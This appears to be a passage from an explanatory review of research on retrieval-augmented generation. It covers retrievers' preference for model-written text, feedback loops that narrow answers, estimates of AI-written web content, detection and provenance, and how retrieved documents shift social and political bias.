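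### Where the two explanations fit together

In both explanations, a retriever learns to favour a feature of the writing that is irrelevant to the question and more common in text written by language models. Low perplexity could be one of the features that retrievers learn to favour from relevance labels. The temperature experiment fits this combined view well, because its main results come from ANCE, one of the five label-trained retrievers. ANCE may have learned from MS MARCO that predictable passages are more often relevant.

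The claim that retrievers built on models like BERT inherently prefer text written by language models does not fit the results for SimCSE and Contriever. Both start from such models, but they often favoured human-written text before they were trained on labelled data.

Xion and Nejdl also doubt that perplexity matters much even after training on labels. For each pair of versions, they checked whether the one that was more predictable to the retriever also got the higher score. On SciFact, this happened with Contriever 42.2% of the time before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Contriever favoured the less predictable version slightly more often. The objection is useful but not decisive, because they measured predictability by attaching BERT's original word-prediction component to a retriever whose vectors had since changed, and the two may no longer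 work well together.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the preference comes mainly from training data, with perplexity as one of several features involved. A more direct test would be to repeat the temperature experiment on a retriever trained without relevance labels, then train it on MS MARCO and run the experiment again. If training on labels makes the retriever score predictable text higher, the effect of temperature should appear or grow only after that training.

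### Remedies and their cost

To lower the scores of model-written documents, an operator would first have to identify them. Potthast (2026), in a keynote on RAG, reports that detecting such text has proved harder than expected. The remedies that researchers have tested avoid this problem by changing how the retriever scores everything, using either a sample of paired passages or a different choice of training examples.

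The right target for correcting source bias is not obvious. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems*, want retrievers to rank documents by their content, not their source. The 2023 study that named source bias allows for other aims. For instance, users may not care who wrote a good answer, but a platform that wants people to keep writing may choose to favour human work. That study proposed penalising a retriever during training whenever it scores the model-written version of a document above the human one. As the researchers increased the penalty, ANCE's relative difference on SciFact went from −47% to +15% and then to +135%. Its ranking of human-written documents did not get worse, but the strongest penalties created a bias towards human text that was larger than the original bias towards model text.

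**Subtracting the perplexity effect.** Wang and colleagues correct the scores of a finished retriever without training it again:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \beta_2 P$$

Since β₂ is usually negative, the correction adds points to passages with high perplexity. β₂ was estimated from only 128 training examples for DL19, a set of web search queries, and then applied to other datasets. On DL19, the correction reduced TAS-B's relative difference from −49% to −10%. On SCIDOCS, where TAS-B had almost no bias before correction (−2%), it produced a preference of +23% for human text. BERT and ANCE showed the same problem on SCIDOCS, so an operator would need to measure the bias on their own documents before correcting it.

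The method usually lowered relevance scores (NDCG@3, out of 100) by less than two points, and some scores rose slightly. The largest drop was for BERT on medical questions about Covid-19, from 53.7 to 45.9. The method also favours any text that is hard to predict, which could include garbled or badly written pages.

**Balancing the negative examples.** If retrievers learn the preference from labels because positives and negatives differ in style, making the negatives more like the positives should weaken it. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with three sets of negatives. The first contained only passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, so the positives and negatives came from the same pool. The second added one "hard negative" per question, a passage that a search returns but nobody has marked as relevant. The third contained only hard negatives.

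| Negatives used in training | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Both kinds | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Hard negatives only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

The result matches the prediction, but the first column overstates the remedy's effect because preferences in opposite directions cancel out in an average. When Huang and colleagues repeated the training three times and measured the size of each preference regardless of direction, the remedy cut the typical preference roughly in half. A clear preference for model text remained on the Covid-19 questions (−0.182).

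The loss of relevance was small on average but uneven. On MS MARCO's own questions, the score was the same as with both kinds of negatives, but on DL19 it fell from 0.706 to 0.640. Developers use hard negatives because they help a retriever learn fine distinctions. Removing them therefore changes the difficulty of the task as well as the style of the negatives, which complicates the explanation.

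**Removing a direction from the vectors.** The third remedy also works on a finished retriever. Huang and colleagues subtracted each human passage's vector from that of its model-written counterpart and averaged the differences. They scaled the average to length one and called it n. They then removed that component from every passage vector v:

$$v' = v - \langle v, n\rangle\, n$$

The product ⟨v, n⟩ measures how far v extends in the direction n, so v′ no longer extends in that direction. To check that the method would transfer, they always estimated n from datasets other than the one they were testing.

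ANCE's average across the 14 datasets went from −0.106 to −0.014. The other retrievers improved less. DRAGON, for example, went from −0.099 to −0.067. A single direction cannot describe every rewrite. The model's version of one passage in a fact-checking dataset had shifted the opposite way from the average, so the correction would not suit it.

Huang and colleagues compared removing this direction with subtracting the perplexity effect, using five retrievers and five datasets. On average, 51% of the original preference remained after removing the direction and 65% after subtracting the perplexity effect. Most of the advantage came from ANCE, where the figures were 14% and 83%. For DRAGON, RetroMAE and TAS-B, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other. The comparison covers only the remaining preference, so it does not show which method reduces relevance less. Removing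 the direction could plausibly reduce relevance, because the direction that separates model text from human text overlaps with the one that separates positives from negatives. Removing it may therefore discard part of what the retriever uses to recognise a good answer.

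## What happens when systems retrieve text that models wrote?

Source bias matters more when a model-written page began as an answer system's own output, like the resident's post that repeats the council chatbot's invented 7 o'clock opening time. Someone may publish the next answer too, and so on. In symbols, the loop is

$$a_t = G\big(q,\,R(q, D_t)\big), \qquad D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{a_t\}$$

where D is the corpus in round t, R is the retriever, G is the generator and a is its answer to the question q. Each answer joins the corpus that the next answer draws on.

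In the retrieval loop, only the corpus changes between rounds, and the model's parameters stay the same. In *model collapse*, by contrast, developers train a new model on an older model's output, and the text becomes less varied with each generation. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates model collapse with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is about a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens and someone re-weights the die to match those ten rolls, it will never land on 2 again. In the retrieval loop, an operator who finds the bad page can delete it. But the loop's effects may also be stronger than those of model collapse, because an answer draws on perhaps ten passages instead of a whole training set.

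### The first tests, in 2024

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated the loop for ten rounds in *Spiral of Silence*, using 200 questions from each of four public question sets. The title refers to a 1974 theory that people keep unpopular views to themselves to avoid isolation, which makes the dominant view look even stronger. The simulation started with a human-written corpus. In the first round, the researchers added answers that five language models, including GPT-3.5, had written without looking anything up. After that, the models answered from retrieved passages, and the researchers added each answer to the corpus after using software to delete phrases that revealed that a model had written it.

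The new text improved search at first. On one set of trivia questions, the share with a correct answer in keyword search's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. But between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five fell by an average of 21.4% on one question set and 19.4% on another. The accuracy of the models' final answers hardly changed.

One plausible explanation is that the loop mainly removed correct passages for questions the models were already getting wrong. If several models give the same wrong answer, copies of it can fill the top five results and push out the human passage with the right answer. The search score falls, but the final answer is wrong either way. The loss would still harm anyone who reads the sources, or a better model that could have used the missing passage.

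The generator can also strengthen the loop if it relies more on model-written passages than on others. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested this by giving models two passages for each question, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. The study kept only questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer, matched the passages' average lengths, and shuffled their order. GPT-4 answered 91.34% of questions correctly when only the generated passage led to the right answer, but 17.69% when only the retrieved passage did. It had answered all of the questions in the second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone.

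Agreement with the models' parametric knowledge does not fully explain why they favored generated passages. The researchers tested this explanation on questions for which a model's unaided answer differed from both passages. GPT-3.5 still followed its own generated passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%, and it gave its unaided answer in under 1% of cases. The researchers identified two other causes of the preference.

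- **Similarity to the question.** The generated passages shared more words with the question, and the preference was stronger where this gap was wider. A passage that echoes the question's phrasing gives its answer more directly than one that requires the reader to connect synonyms.
- **Completeness.** The retrieval software had cut Wikipedia into pieces of about 100 words, often in mid-thought, while each generated passage was a finished text.

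The researchers tested the second cause by having models write longer passages and cutting them to the same length. They measured the preference for generated passages as (g − r)/(g + r), where g is the share of answers that matched the generated passage and r is the share that matched the retrieved one. Cutting the passages lowered this score from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B.

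Completeness should matter less on the real web, because a RAG system splits model-written pages into passages, as it does any other page. Similarity to the question would still matter, especially for pages that someone produced by asking a chatbot the same question.

### When synthetic pages fill the results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated a web filling up with content-farm articles. The researchers, from the South Korean search company NAVER, collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 search questions. GPT-5-nano, a small model of the kind a content farm might use to save money, then wrote 20 articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten pages. The researchers added these articles one at a time. The table shows the results with keyword search.

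| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of the top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |

With a language model as the ranker, synthetic pages ended up with 80.0% of the top ten, and accuracy was 70.2%.

Keyword search showed no preference for model-written text in the paired tests by Dai and colleagues, so the result here needs another explanation. One possible explanation is the prompt, in which Yu and colleagues told the model to act as a search engine optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the original pages. Another is that the synthetic pages were better. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, probably because an article that combines several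 pages is more likely to include the answer. A system that ranked pages only by relevance and accuracy would also have placed them higher.

Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because accuracy holds steady while the variety of sources shrinks. Their worry is reasonable, since twenty articles built from the same ten pages may look like twenty sources, but their agreement confirms nothing. However, every synthetic article in the experiment drew on the original pages and never on an earlier synthetic article, so mistakes could not build up. The synthetic pages were also mostly sound. When the researchers added deliberately misleading pages instead, the language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out of the top ten, while keyword search gave them 19% of the top-ten places by the end.

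### When a model reads its own answers

Druck and Smith did run the full loop, on 1,019 questions. Most asked for comparisons, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and the rest asked for general advice. Each simulation began with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question in January 2026. A model wrote ten answers from these pages, then expanded one or all of the answers into online articles without changing the substance. The articles became part of the source material for the next round.

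The researchers tried three versions, and the table compares them on the same 101 comparison questions. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items.

| What happens in each round | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New articles replace every source | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| One new article replaces one original source | 3.0% | 88.1% |
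| One new article joins a searchable pool and competes with the originals | 2.0% | 77.2% |

Of all 1,528 simulations, which also covered Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse. For the advice questions, collapse meant that every sampled pair of answers said essentially the same thing. About 8% of the simulations already counted as collapsed in the first round, so the loop accounts for a little over 70 percentage points. In one of the larger experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%.

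Which answers survived depended partly on chance. The streamer xQc appeared in half of GPT-5.2's ten answers at the start and in all of them five rounds later, while Ninja, another streamer the model had often named, no longer appeared. When the researchers ran the same question nine times, a different set of names survived each time. Even items that appeared in all ten initial answers dropped out 7–10% of the time.

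The speed of the collapse suggests that the new articles had more influence than their numbers would explain. After the first swap, when one new article was among at least four original pages, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed. At that point, the models cited 38.9% of the articles based on their own answers, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% of the human-written ones. GPT-5.2 rated the new articles as better organised and more direct, but these differences explain only part of the gap. Among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited their own articles 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%.

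Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own answers, but they cannot tell whether this is because of the content or the style. In the 2024 test of paired passages, models also favoured passages by other models, though usually less strongly than their own. Those passages, like the articles in the loop, had been written to answer the exact question. The AI-written web pages, which had not been written for the question, gained almost no advantage. Whether a text is tailored to the question may therefore matter more than whether a model wrote it.

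Several assumptions make collapse more likely in these simulations than on the web. The simulations add no new human text, so the original pages' share can only shrink. Each round adds an article based on the model's answer, always on the same question and with the same model. Two of the three versions also force the new article into the context, even if a search would not have found it. Druck and Smith reply that machine-written text is so cheap to produce that its share will keep growing anyway. In their control runs, which added no articles, the answers did not collapse.

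Both researchers work for Graphite, a marketing firm, and marketers most want to influence the answers to comparison questions. That is a reason to look for replication, though the firm has released the raw data. The study left out questions with one right answer, so it measured a loss of variety, not a rise in falsehoods. The equivalent on the council's site would be a chatbot that recommends the same three of the town's dozen swimming classes to every parent, partly by chance.

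### How much web text did models write?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages with enough text to judge contained writing that a model had generated or edited. The study analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. The share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, but it is still much lower than Europol forecast. In 2022 the European police agency estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

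Such figures depend on software that guesses whether a model wrote a text, and the guesses need correcting. If a detector flags a share f of pages, wrongly flags a share u of human pages and catches a share s of model-written ones, the true share p is

$$p = \frac{f-u}{s-u}$$

The main detector in this study was an open version of Pangram. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages archived before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web. In tests on English text written entirely by models, it caught about 72%. If it flagged 25% of today's English pages (an invented figure), the corrected share would be (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or about 30%. Visokay and colleagues' calculation also used a second detector for English and separate error rates for different kinds of page.

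The correction is least reliable outside English, where the detector caught only 36% of model-written test passages. Visokay and colleagues regard that rate as a minimum. If the detector catches a larger share on real pages, their estimate of 17.0% for non-English pages is too high. They estimate 32.8% for English-only pages.

Models had written or edited text on an estimated 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. The share was 11.6% on sites at the centre of the web's network of links and 27.5% on those at the edge. A search that favours well-linked official sites should therefore retrieve less of this text than one that accepts any page with matching words.

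In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center used the same archive and open detector but reached a much lower figure, finding signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. This is the uncorrected share of flagged pages, but correcting it with the 1% false-positive rate that Pew reports for early pages and the 72% detection rate above would raise it only to about 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices. The two teams set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other surrounding text and excluded very short pages. Choices like these can evidently change an estimate for "the web" more than twofold.

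Estimates for new material are higher, because much of the web predates ChatGPT. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classed about 35% of newly published English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the share at about 50% of new English-language articles, with little change since early 2025. The model-written share of all pages can still rise while the share of new articles holds steady, since each month adds more model-written text.

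Dolezal and colleagues also checked whether the web became less accurate in months when models wrote more of the new text. They found no significant link with factual errors, but this is weak evidence of safety because they had only 33 monthly samples. They did find that the new sites became more alike in meaning, and that the model-written ones were 33% more similar to one another than the human-written ones. This fits the simulations, in which variety fell more clearly than accuracy.

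### How many cited pages did models write?

The pages an answer system cites matter more to its answers than the average web page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four systems. They then ran the commercial version of Pangram on the 19,154 cited pages they could read, and it classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

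These figures are probably underestimates. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tried the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and it missed 31%. Graphite reports that the same company's detector missed only 1.4% of test articles, but Graphite's researchers had generated those articles with simple prompts. Articles that publishers have edited may be harder to recognise, and some of the 105 may have had human authors.

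Druck and Smith obtained a far higher figure for ChatGPT. The detector GPTZero classed 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. In June the share was 45.8% for comparison questions, which attract mass-produced "best of" lists, and 27.5% for advice questions. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with Graphite's own statement earlier in the year that AI-generated articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT". That statement came from a separate study, and Graphite has promised a fuller analysis of the new figures.

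None of these studies counts the pages that matter most for the loop, those that repeat a system's own answer to the user's question. Druck and Smith could not identify such pages among those ChatGPT cited. Systems retrieve a good deal of model-written text, but nobody has shown that their answers are already collapsing because of it.

### Filters and provenance records

Filtering model-written pages out of the corpus would help, but the detector's error rates on English text mean that many would remain. In a corpus of 1,000 English pages, 328 of them model-written, the filter would remove about 236 of the model-written pages and wrongly remove about 30 human ones. About 13% of the remaining pages would still be model-written. The filter would wrongly remove a much larger share of human pages that mix English with another language. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector flagged 28.5%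 of such pages from before 2022, possibly because it reacted to the sites' templates.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reduced these errors by judging whole websites. Its software takes 15 pages from a site, discards menus and repeated text, and scores each page by how predictable it is to a language model. A simple classifier then uses the spread of scores to decide whether models wrote most of the site. The classifier missed 15.2% of machine-written test sites when given one page per site. With 15 pages, it missed about 2% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites.

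The method is accurate enough to be a plausible filter for mass-produced sites. Of the sites they sampled from Common Crawl in 2026, He and Govindan classed 20.9% as mostly machine-written, and of those in Bing's results for how-to questions in 2025, 13.6%. But the method cannot classify a site with fewer than 15 suitable pages, and it would not flag a busy forum that contains one pasted chatbot answer. The open detector it uses also fails on text from the newest models. A commercial detector would catch that text but would cost more than 300 times as much.

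Yu and colleagues propose "perplexity filters", which would flag very fluent text with few attributions before it enters the corpus, but they did not test one. He and Govindan's software falsely flagged a site that hosts the Bible, which suggests a problem with relying on predictability. The Bible appears so often in training data that its text is highly predictable to models. Laws, standard contracts and official notices could be flagged for the same reason, even though a RAG system should keep them.

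Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would remove accurate pages, and in the NAVER experiment the machine-written pages were right more often than the originals. It would also keep an article that a person wrote after asking a chatbot for the facts, although that article puts the model's answer back into the corpus too. Druck and Smith add that a few missed pages may be enough to start a collapse, since a single article did so in many of their simulations. They suggest making search results more varied instead, but this helps only if different views exist online, and software may struggle to tell a collapse from a real consensus.

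With *provenance records*, a retriever doesn't have to guess a text's origin from its style. Dolezal and colleagues expect detection to become less reliable, and they note that watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model's output, are easy to remove. They favour signed records like those in C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a file's history to the file. A retriever could then check who published a page and whether anyone had altered it since. Yu and colleagues propose "provenance graphs", which could show that twenty articles derive from the same ten pages.

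Neither proposal includes a test in a working answer system. A signature can prove that the council published a timetable, even if the employee who typed it copied the hours from a chatbot. Most existing pages have no such record, so a system that required one would exclude much of what people have written on the web. The idea is easier to apply in a private corpus, where the operator controls what goes in. The council could label everything its chatbot writes and exclude it from later searches. That would stop saved transcripts and automatic summaries from becoming sources, but the resident's post about the 7 o'clock opening would carry no label.

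## Does retrieval make social and political bias in answers worse?

Retrieval can make a language model's answers more or less biased, depending mainly on the retrieved documents. Stereotyped or one-sided documents usually bias the answers in the same direction. But if the model is already more biased than the documents, adding them can make its answers less biased. Retrieval also makes some models more likely to pick an answer when they should say that they cannot tell, so more of their answers can be based on stereotypes.

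### Questions whose right answer is "cannot tell"

The usual test of social bias is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a multiple-choice test by Parrish and colleagues. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) gives the example of a board meeting that could not start because a man and a woman were late. The question is "Who was the secretary?", and the choices are the man, the woman and "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" because nothing in the text identifies the secretary. A model that picks the woman has probably relied on a stereotype.

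A model could score perfectly on such questions by always answering "unknown", so BBQ also has versions that give enough information to answer. In one, the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes, so the right answer is the man.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, score the ambiguous questions with

$$\text{bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\left(\frac{2S}{S+U}-1\right)$$

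where Acc is the share of questions answered correctly with "unknown", S counts the answers that fit the stereotype, and U counts the other answers. The second bracket measures which way the model leans when it does pick someone, and the first measures how often it picks.

In an invented example, a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 14 and goes against it in 6. Its score is the share of answers other than "unknown" (0.2) times the lean toward the stereotype among those answers (0.4), or 0.08. If retrieved documents lead it to answer "unknown" only 60 times, and the other 40 answers split 28 to 12, the lean stays the same but the score doubles to 0.16. The increase matters because users see twice as many stereotyped answers, but it comes from the model answering "unknown" less often, not from a stronger lean toward the stereotype.

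### Three levels of care

Hu and colleagues imagine three people setting up a RAG system. One uses a collection of documents as found. Another removes only the most widely discussed biases, such as those about race and gender. The third removes every kind of bias they can find. The researchers tested these cases with BBQ and two other tasks: predicting from a pupil's records whether their reading score was high or low, and continuing a conversation with someone who mentions their identity ("Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother."). Part of each dataset served as the corpus, from which the system retrieved five items for each question.

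In the uncleaned pupil records, the "unfair" items listed every girl as a high scorer and every boy as a low scorer. Without retrieval, the shares of girls and boys that Qwen3-8B predicted to score high differed by 0.059. With retrieval, the gap grew to 0.184 when a fifth of the records were unfair and to 0.452 when all of them were. Llama 3.2 3B's gap never exceeded 0.020, perhaps because that model gave nearly every pupil the same prediction.

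**Partial cleaning.** Biased items in one category sometimes made answers in another less fair. With GPT-4o, biased items about nationality or sexual orientation made answers about race less fair, even though the corpus contained no biased items about race. GPT-4o mini showed different links between categories, and in some categories the unrelated biased items made answers fairer. For Qwen3-8B, every change in the religion score was a multiple of 11.1 points, which suggests that only a few answers could account for each change. The experiment is decent evidence that bias in one category can affect answers in another, but weak evidence about which categories affect each other.

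**Full cleaning.** Even the cleaned corpus increased bias. The table shows how many of 1,046 BBQ answers were biased.

| Model | No documents | Cleaned corpus | Unfair corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 220 | 330 | 360 |
| GPT-4o mini | 224 | 354 | 340 |

With GPT-4o, most of the increase in bias occurred even when the documents were supposedly fair. With GPT-4o mini, the cleaned corpus did slightly worse than the unfair one. Hu and colleagues explain that retrieved text makes a model more confident, so it gives fewer neutral replies such as "I do not know". Similarly, some models abstain less on factual questions when they have documents.

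However, the cleaned documents were unusual because each was a solved puzzle in the style of BBQ that ended by naming the right person. One test question described a parent who was considering lending a car to either their kid or their elderly mother, and asked who was reckless. One retrieved document contained almost the same story, but added that the daughter had previously been caught drinking and driving, and ended by naming the elderly parent as the one who was *not* reckless. The model answered "Not known" without retrieval, but chose the elderly mother with it.

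The puzzles may have taught the model that the answer to such questions is always a person, since the cleaned corpus had no puzzles whose answer was "unknown". The documents were also not obviously free of stereotypes. In one, an obese student was no help with a chemistry project, "as expected", and the skinny student was more intelligent. Hu and colleagues argue that retrieved text is inseparable from RAG, so its effects are effects of RAG. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether ordinary prose would have the same effect. Adding solved puzzles with the answer "cannot be determined" would be a useful control.

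The pupil records avoid this problem, and the unaltered records also widened Qwen3-8B's gap between girls and boys, from 0.059 to 0.119. The researchers treated these records as fair, so some of the increase may reflect a real difference in reading scores. But among pupils who really had scored high, the gap grew from 0.040 to 0.145, which is harder to justify by a difference in scores.

Model size also seems to matter. On BBQ, the cleaned corpus raised Qwen3-8B's bias score from 2.6 to 12.3 out of 100, but Qwen3-14B's only from 0.3 to 0.6. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) also found that retrieval often made small models such as Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B less fair.

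### Documents, retriever or generator?

Zhang and colleagues collected 66,695 sentences about gender, age, race and religion to separate the documents' influence from the model's. The sentences came from datasets that pair each stereotype with its reverse, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive". The researchers could therefore supply only stereotypes, only reversed stereotypes or a mixture, with ten sentences for each BBQ question. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on the ambiguous questions, where zero means no lean and a positive score means a lean towards groups with historical advantages.

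| Type of bias | No documents | Stereotypes only | Mixture | Reversed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Age | 41.8 | 32.6 | 29.7 | 17.8 |
| Race | 10.0 | 25.0 | 16.6 | 6.5 |
| Religion | 8.9 | 14.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

GPT-3.5 already had a strong age bias, and even the stereotyped sentences reduced it. Across five models and four types of bias, the stereotyped sentences moved the bias score further from zero in 17 of 20 cases. The mixture, which is closer to what a real corpus might hold, moved it further from zero in ten cases, closer in seven and not at all in three. The results support the abstract's finding that RAG often amplifies the bias in documents when the collection is stereotyped, but they are much less clear when it is mixed.

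The pattern was similar in Chinese and sometimes stronger. Stereotypes raised Qwen-7B-Instruct's score from 7.8 to 46.0. In Japanese, even the reversed stereotypes raised the scores of all four models tested. These results are less reliable than the English ones because the researchers had to translate the sentences by machine. They suspect the translation added bias in Chinese and lost nuances in Japanese, which often omits pronouns.

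The choice of retriever affected bias less than the choice of documents. For gender bias in English, switching from documents with reversed stereotypes to documents with ordinary ones changed the five models' scores by 10 to 19 points, while switching between three retrievers changed them by 1 to 8. Keyword search returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences (46%), but GPT-3.5 gave its most biased answers when using it. Counting stereotyped documents is therefore a poor way to predict their effect on answers.

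Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) seem to disagree in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, because they found that the retriever had the largest influence on fairness. They gave Llama 3 8B a topic and two Wikipedia subjects, such as a woman and a man, and asked which subject was relevant to the topic. The model could also answer "both", "neither" or that it had too little information. They then changed one component of the system at a time. Compressing the retrieved text or letting the system decide whether to search made little difference overall. Replacing the generator with the larger Llama 3 70B shifted the bias towards men but hardly changed accuracy.

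The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because in both, bias depended heavily on the text that reached the generator. Wu and colleagues always searched Wikipedia, so changing the retriever was one of the few ways to change that text, while Zhang and colleagues could replace the whole collection. Both also found that retrieving more documents could help. In the Wikipedia test, gender bias was worst with one document and came closest to zero with five. On BBQ, it rose sharply with the first few sentences and eased after about five.

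Retrieval also made Llama 3 8B less cautious in the Wikipedia test, which involved no solved puzzles. When neither subject was relevant, the model correctly answered "neither" 52% of the time without retrieval and 22% with it, and its tilt towards women grew from 0.065 to 0.169. But when both subjects were relevant, retrieval barely changed the gender gap (from −0.015 to −0.022) and reduced the geographic one, from 0.119 in favour of non-Europeans to 0.029 in favour of Europeans. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

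### How one document's slant reaches the answer

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied questions that have good answers on both sides. One asked for a famous athlete who had broken multiple records, and either a woman or a man could be a correct answer. Another asked how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses, and offered one liberal and one conservative statement. The system retrieved one document for each question. Each answer scored −1 for a man or a liberal view and +1 for a woman or a conservative view, and the bias score is the average.

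| Model | Political, no document | Political, one document | Gender, no document | Gender, one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.51 | −0.52 |

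Ordinary retrieval reduced the liberal lean of all three Llama models and Mistral by more than a third. The retrieved political documents had an average slant of −0.43, which was less liberal than these four models but more liberal than the Gemma models. Gemma 2 9B became more liberal, closer to the documents, while Gemma 2 27B hardly changed. Gender bias changed little.

To see how the slant passes through, Kim and colleagues replaced the retriever's embedding model. They trained versions that favoured different kinds of document and compared the slant of the retrieved documents with the slant of the answers. For each generator, the points fell close to a straight line:

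$$R = sE + L + \varepsilon$$

R is the slant of the answers, and E is the slant of the retrieved documents. The sensitivity s is how much of a change in E reaches the answers, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. L is the model's slant without any documents, and ε covers everything else, including the documents' relevance and quality.

The last term can be large. For Llama 3.1 8B, L is −0.85 on the political questions. Documents with a slant of −0.43 should make the answers even more liberal, but R was −0.50. The published figures imply a line of roughly R = 0.6E − 0.24, so perfectly balanced documents would leave a slant of only about −0.24. Having any relevant document seems to weaken the model's own leaning. It is therefore safer to treat L + ε as a single constant, measured with documents present, than to assume it equals the model's slant without them.

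Sensitivity was higher for gender than for politics. The researchers suggest that developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not to balance the names of famous people. A model's own slant does not predict its sensitivity. Mistral leaned much further left than the Gemma models but responded more to the documents.

### Several documents at once

Most RAG systems supply more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each rank its own weight:

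$$R = c + w_1E_1 + w_2E_2 + \dots + w_kE_k$$

E₁ is the average slant of the documents ranked first across all questions, E₂ is the average slant of those ranked second, and so on. The constant c is the slant that remains when the documents at every rank are balanced.

In this example, a system supplies three documents, with c = −0.30 and weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. **These values and the slants in the table are invented.** Negative numbers again mean liberal.

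| Documents | Slant at rank 1 | Slant at rank 2 | Slant at rank 3 | Predicted slant of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.30 − 0.14 − 0.04 + 0.00 = −0.48 |
| Balanced at every rank | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.30 |
| Tilted to offset the model | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.30 + 0.21 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.00 |
| The same tilt in reverse order | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.30 + 0.035 + 0.08 + 0.06 = −0.125 |

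The answers here still lean when the documents are balanced, because the model has its own lean. To offset it, the system would have to put a conservative document first for 80% of the questions, which gives the required +0.6 (80% conservative minus 20% liberal). Reversing the document order leaves some of the lean in place, although the overall mix of documents stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the real weights for four open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 200 political questions and 220 questions about historical figures, such as whether to name Plato or Susanne Langer as a philosopher whose work had impact. They kept the two groups' documents in separate collections and used software to choose which group filled each rank, and how often, instead of retraining an embedding model. They ran every combination on a grid, with 36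 combinations for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five.

They then hid a fifth of the combinations at a time, fitted the weights to the rest and predicted the hidden results. In the abstract, they report successful predictions in 17 of 24 settings (four models, two kinds of bias, and two, three or five documents), without defining success. For political bias, the predictions accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation. For gender bias, they accounted for about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma with five. Gemma refused more than half of the gender questions when an ordinary search supplied five documents, which may be why the formula fitted its results so badly.

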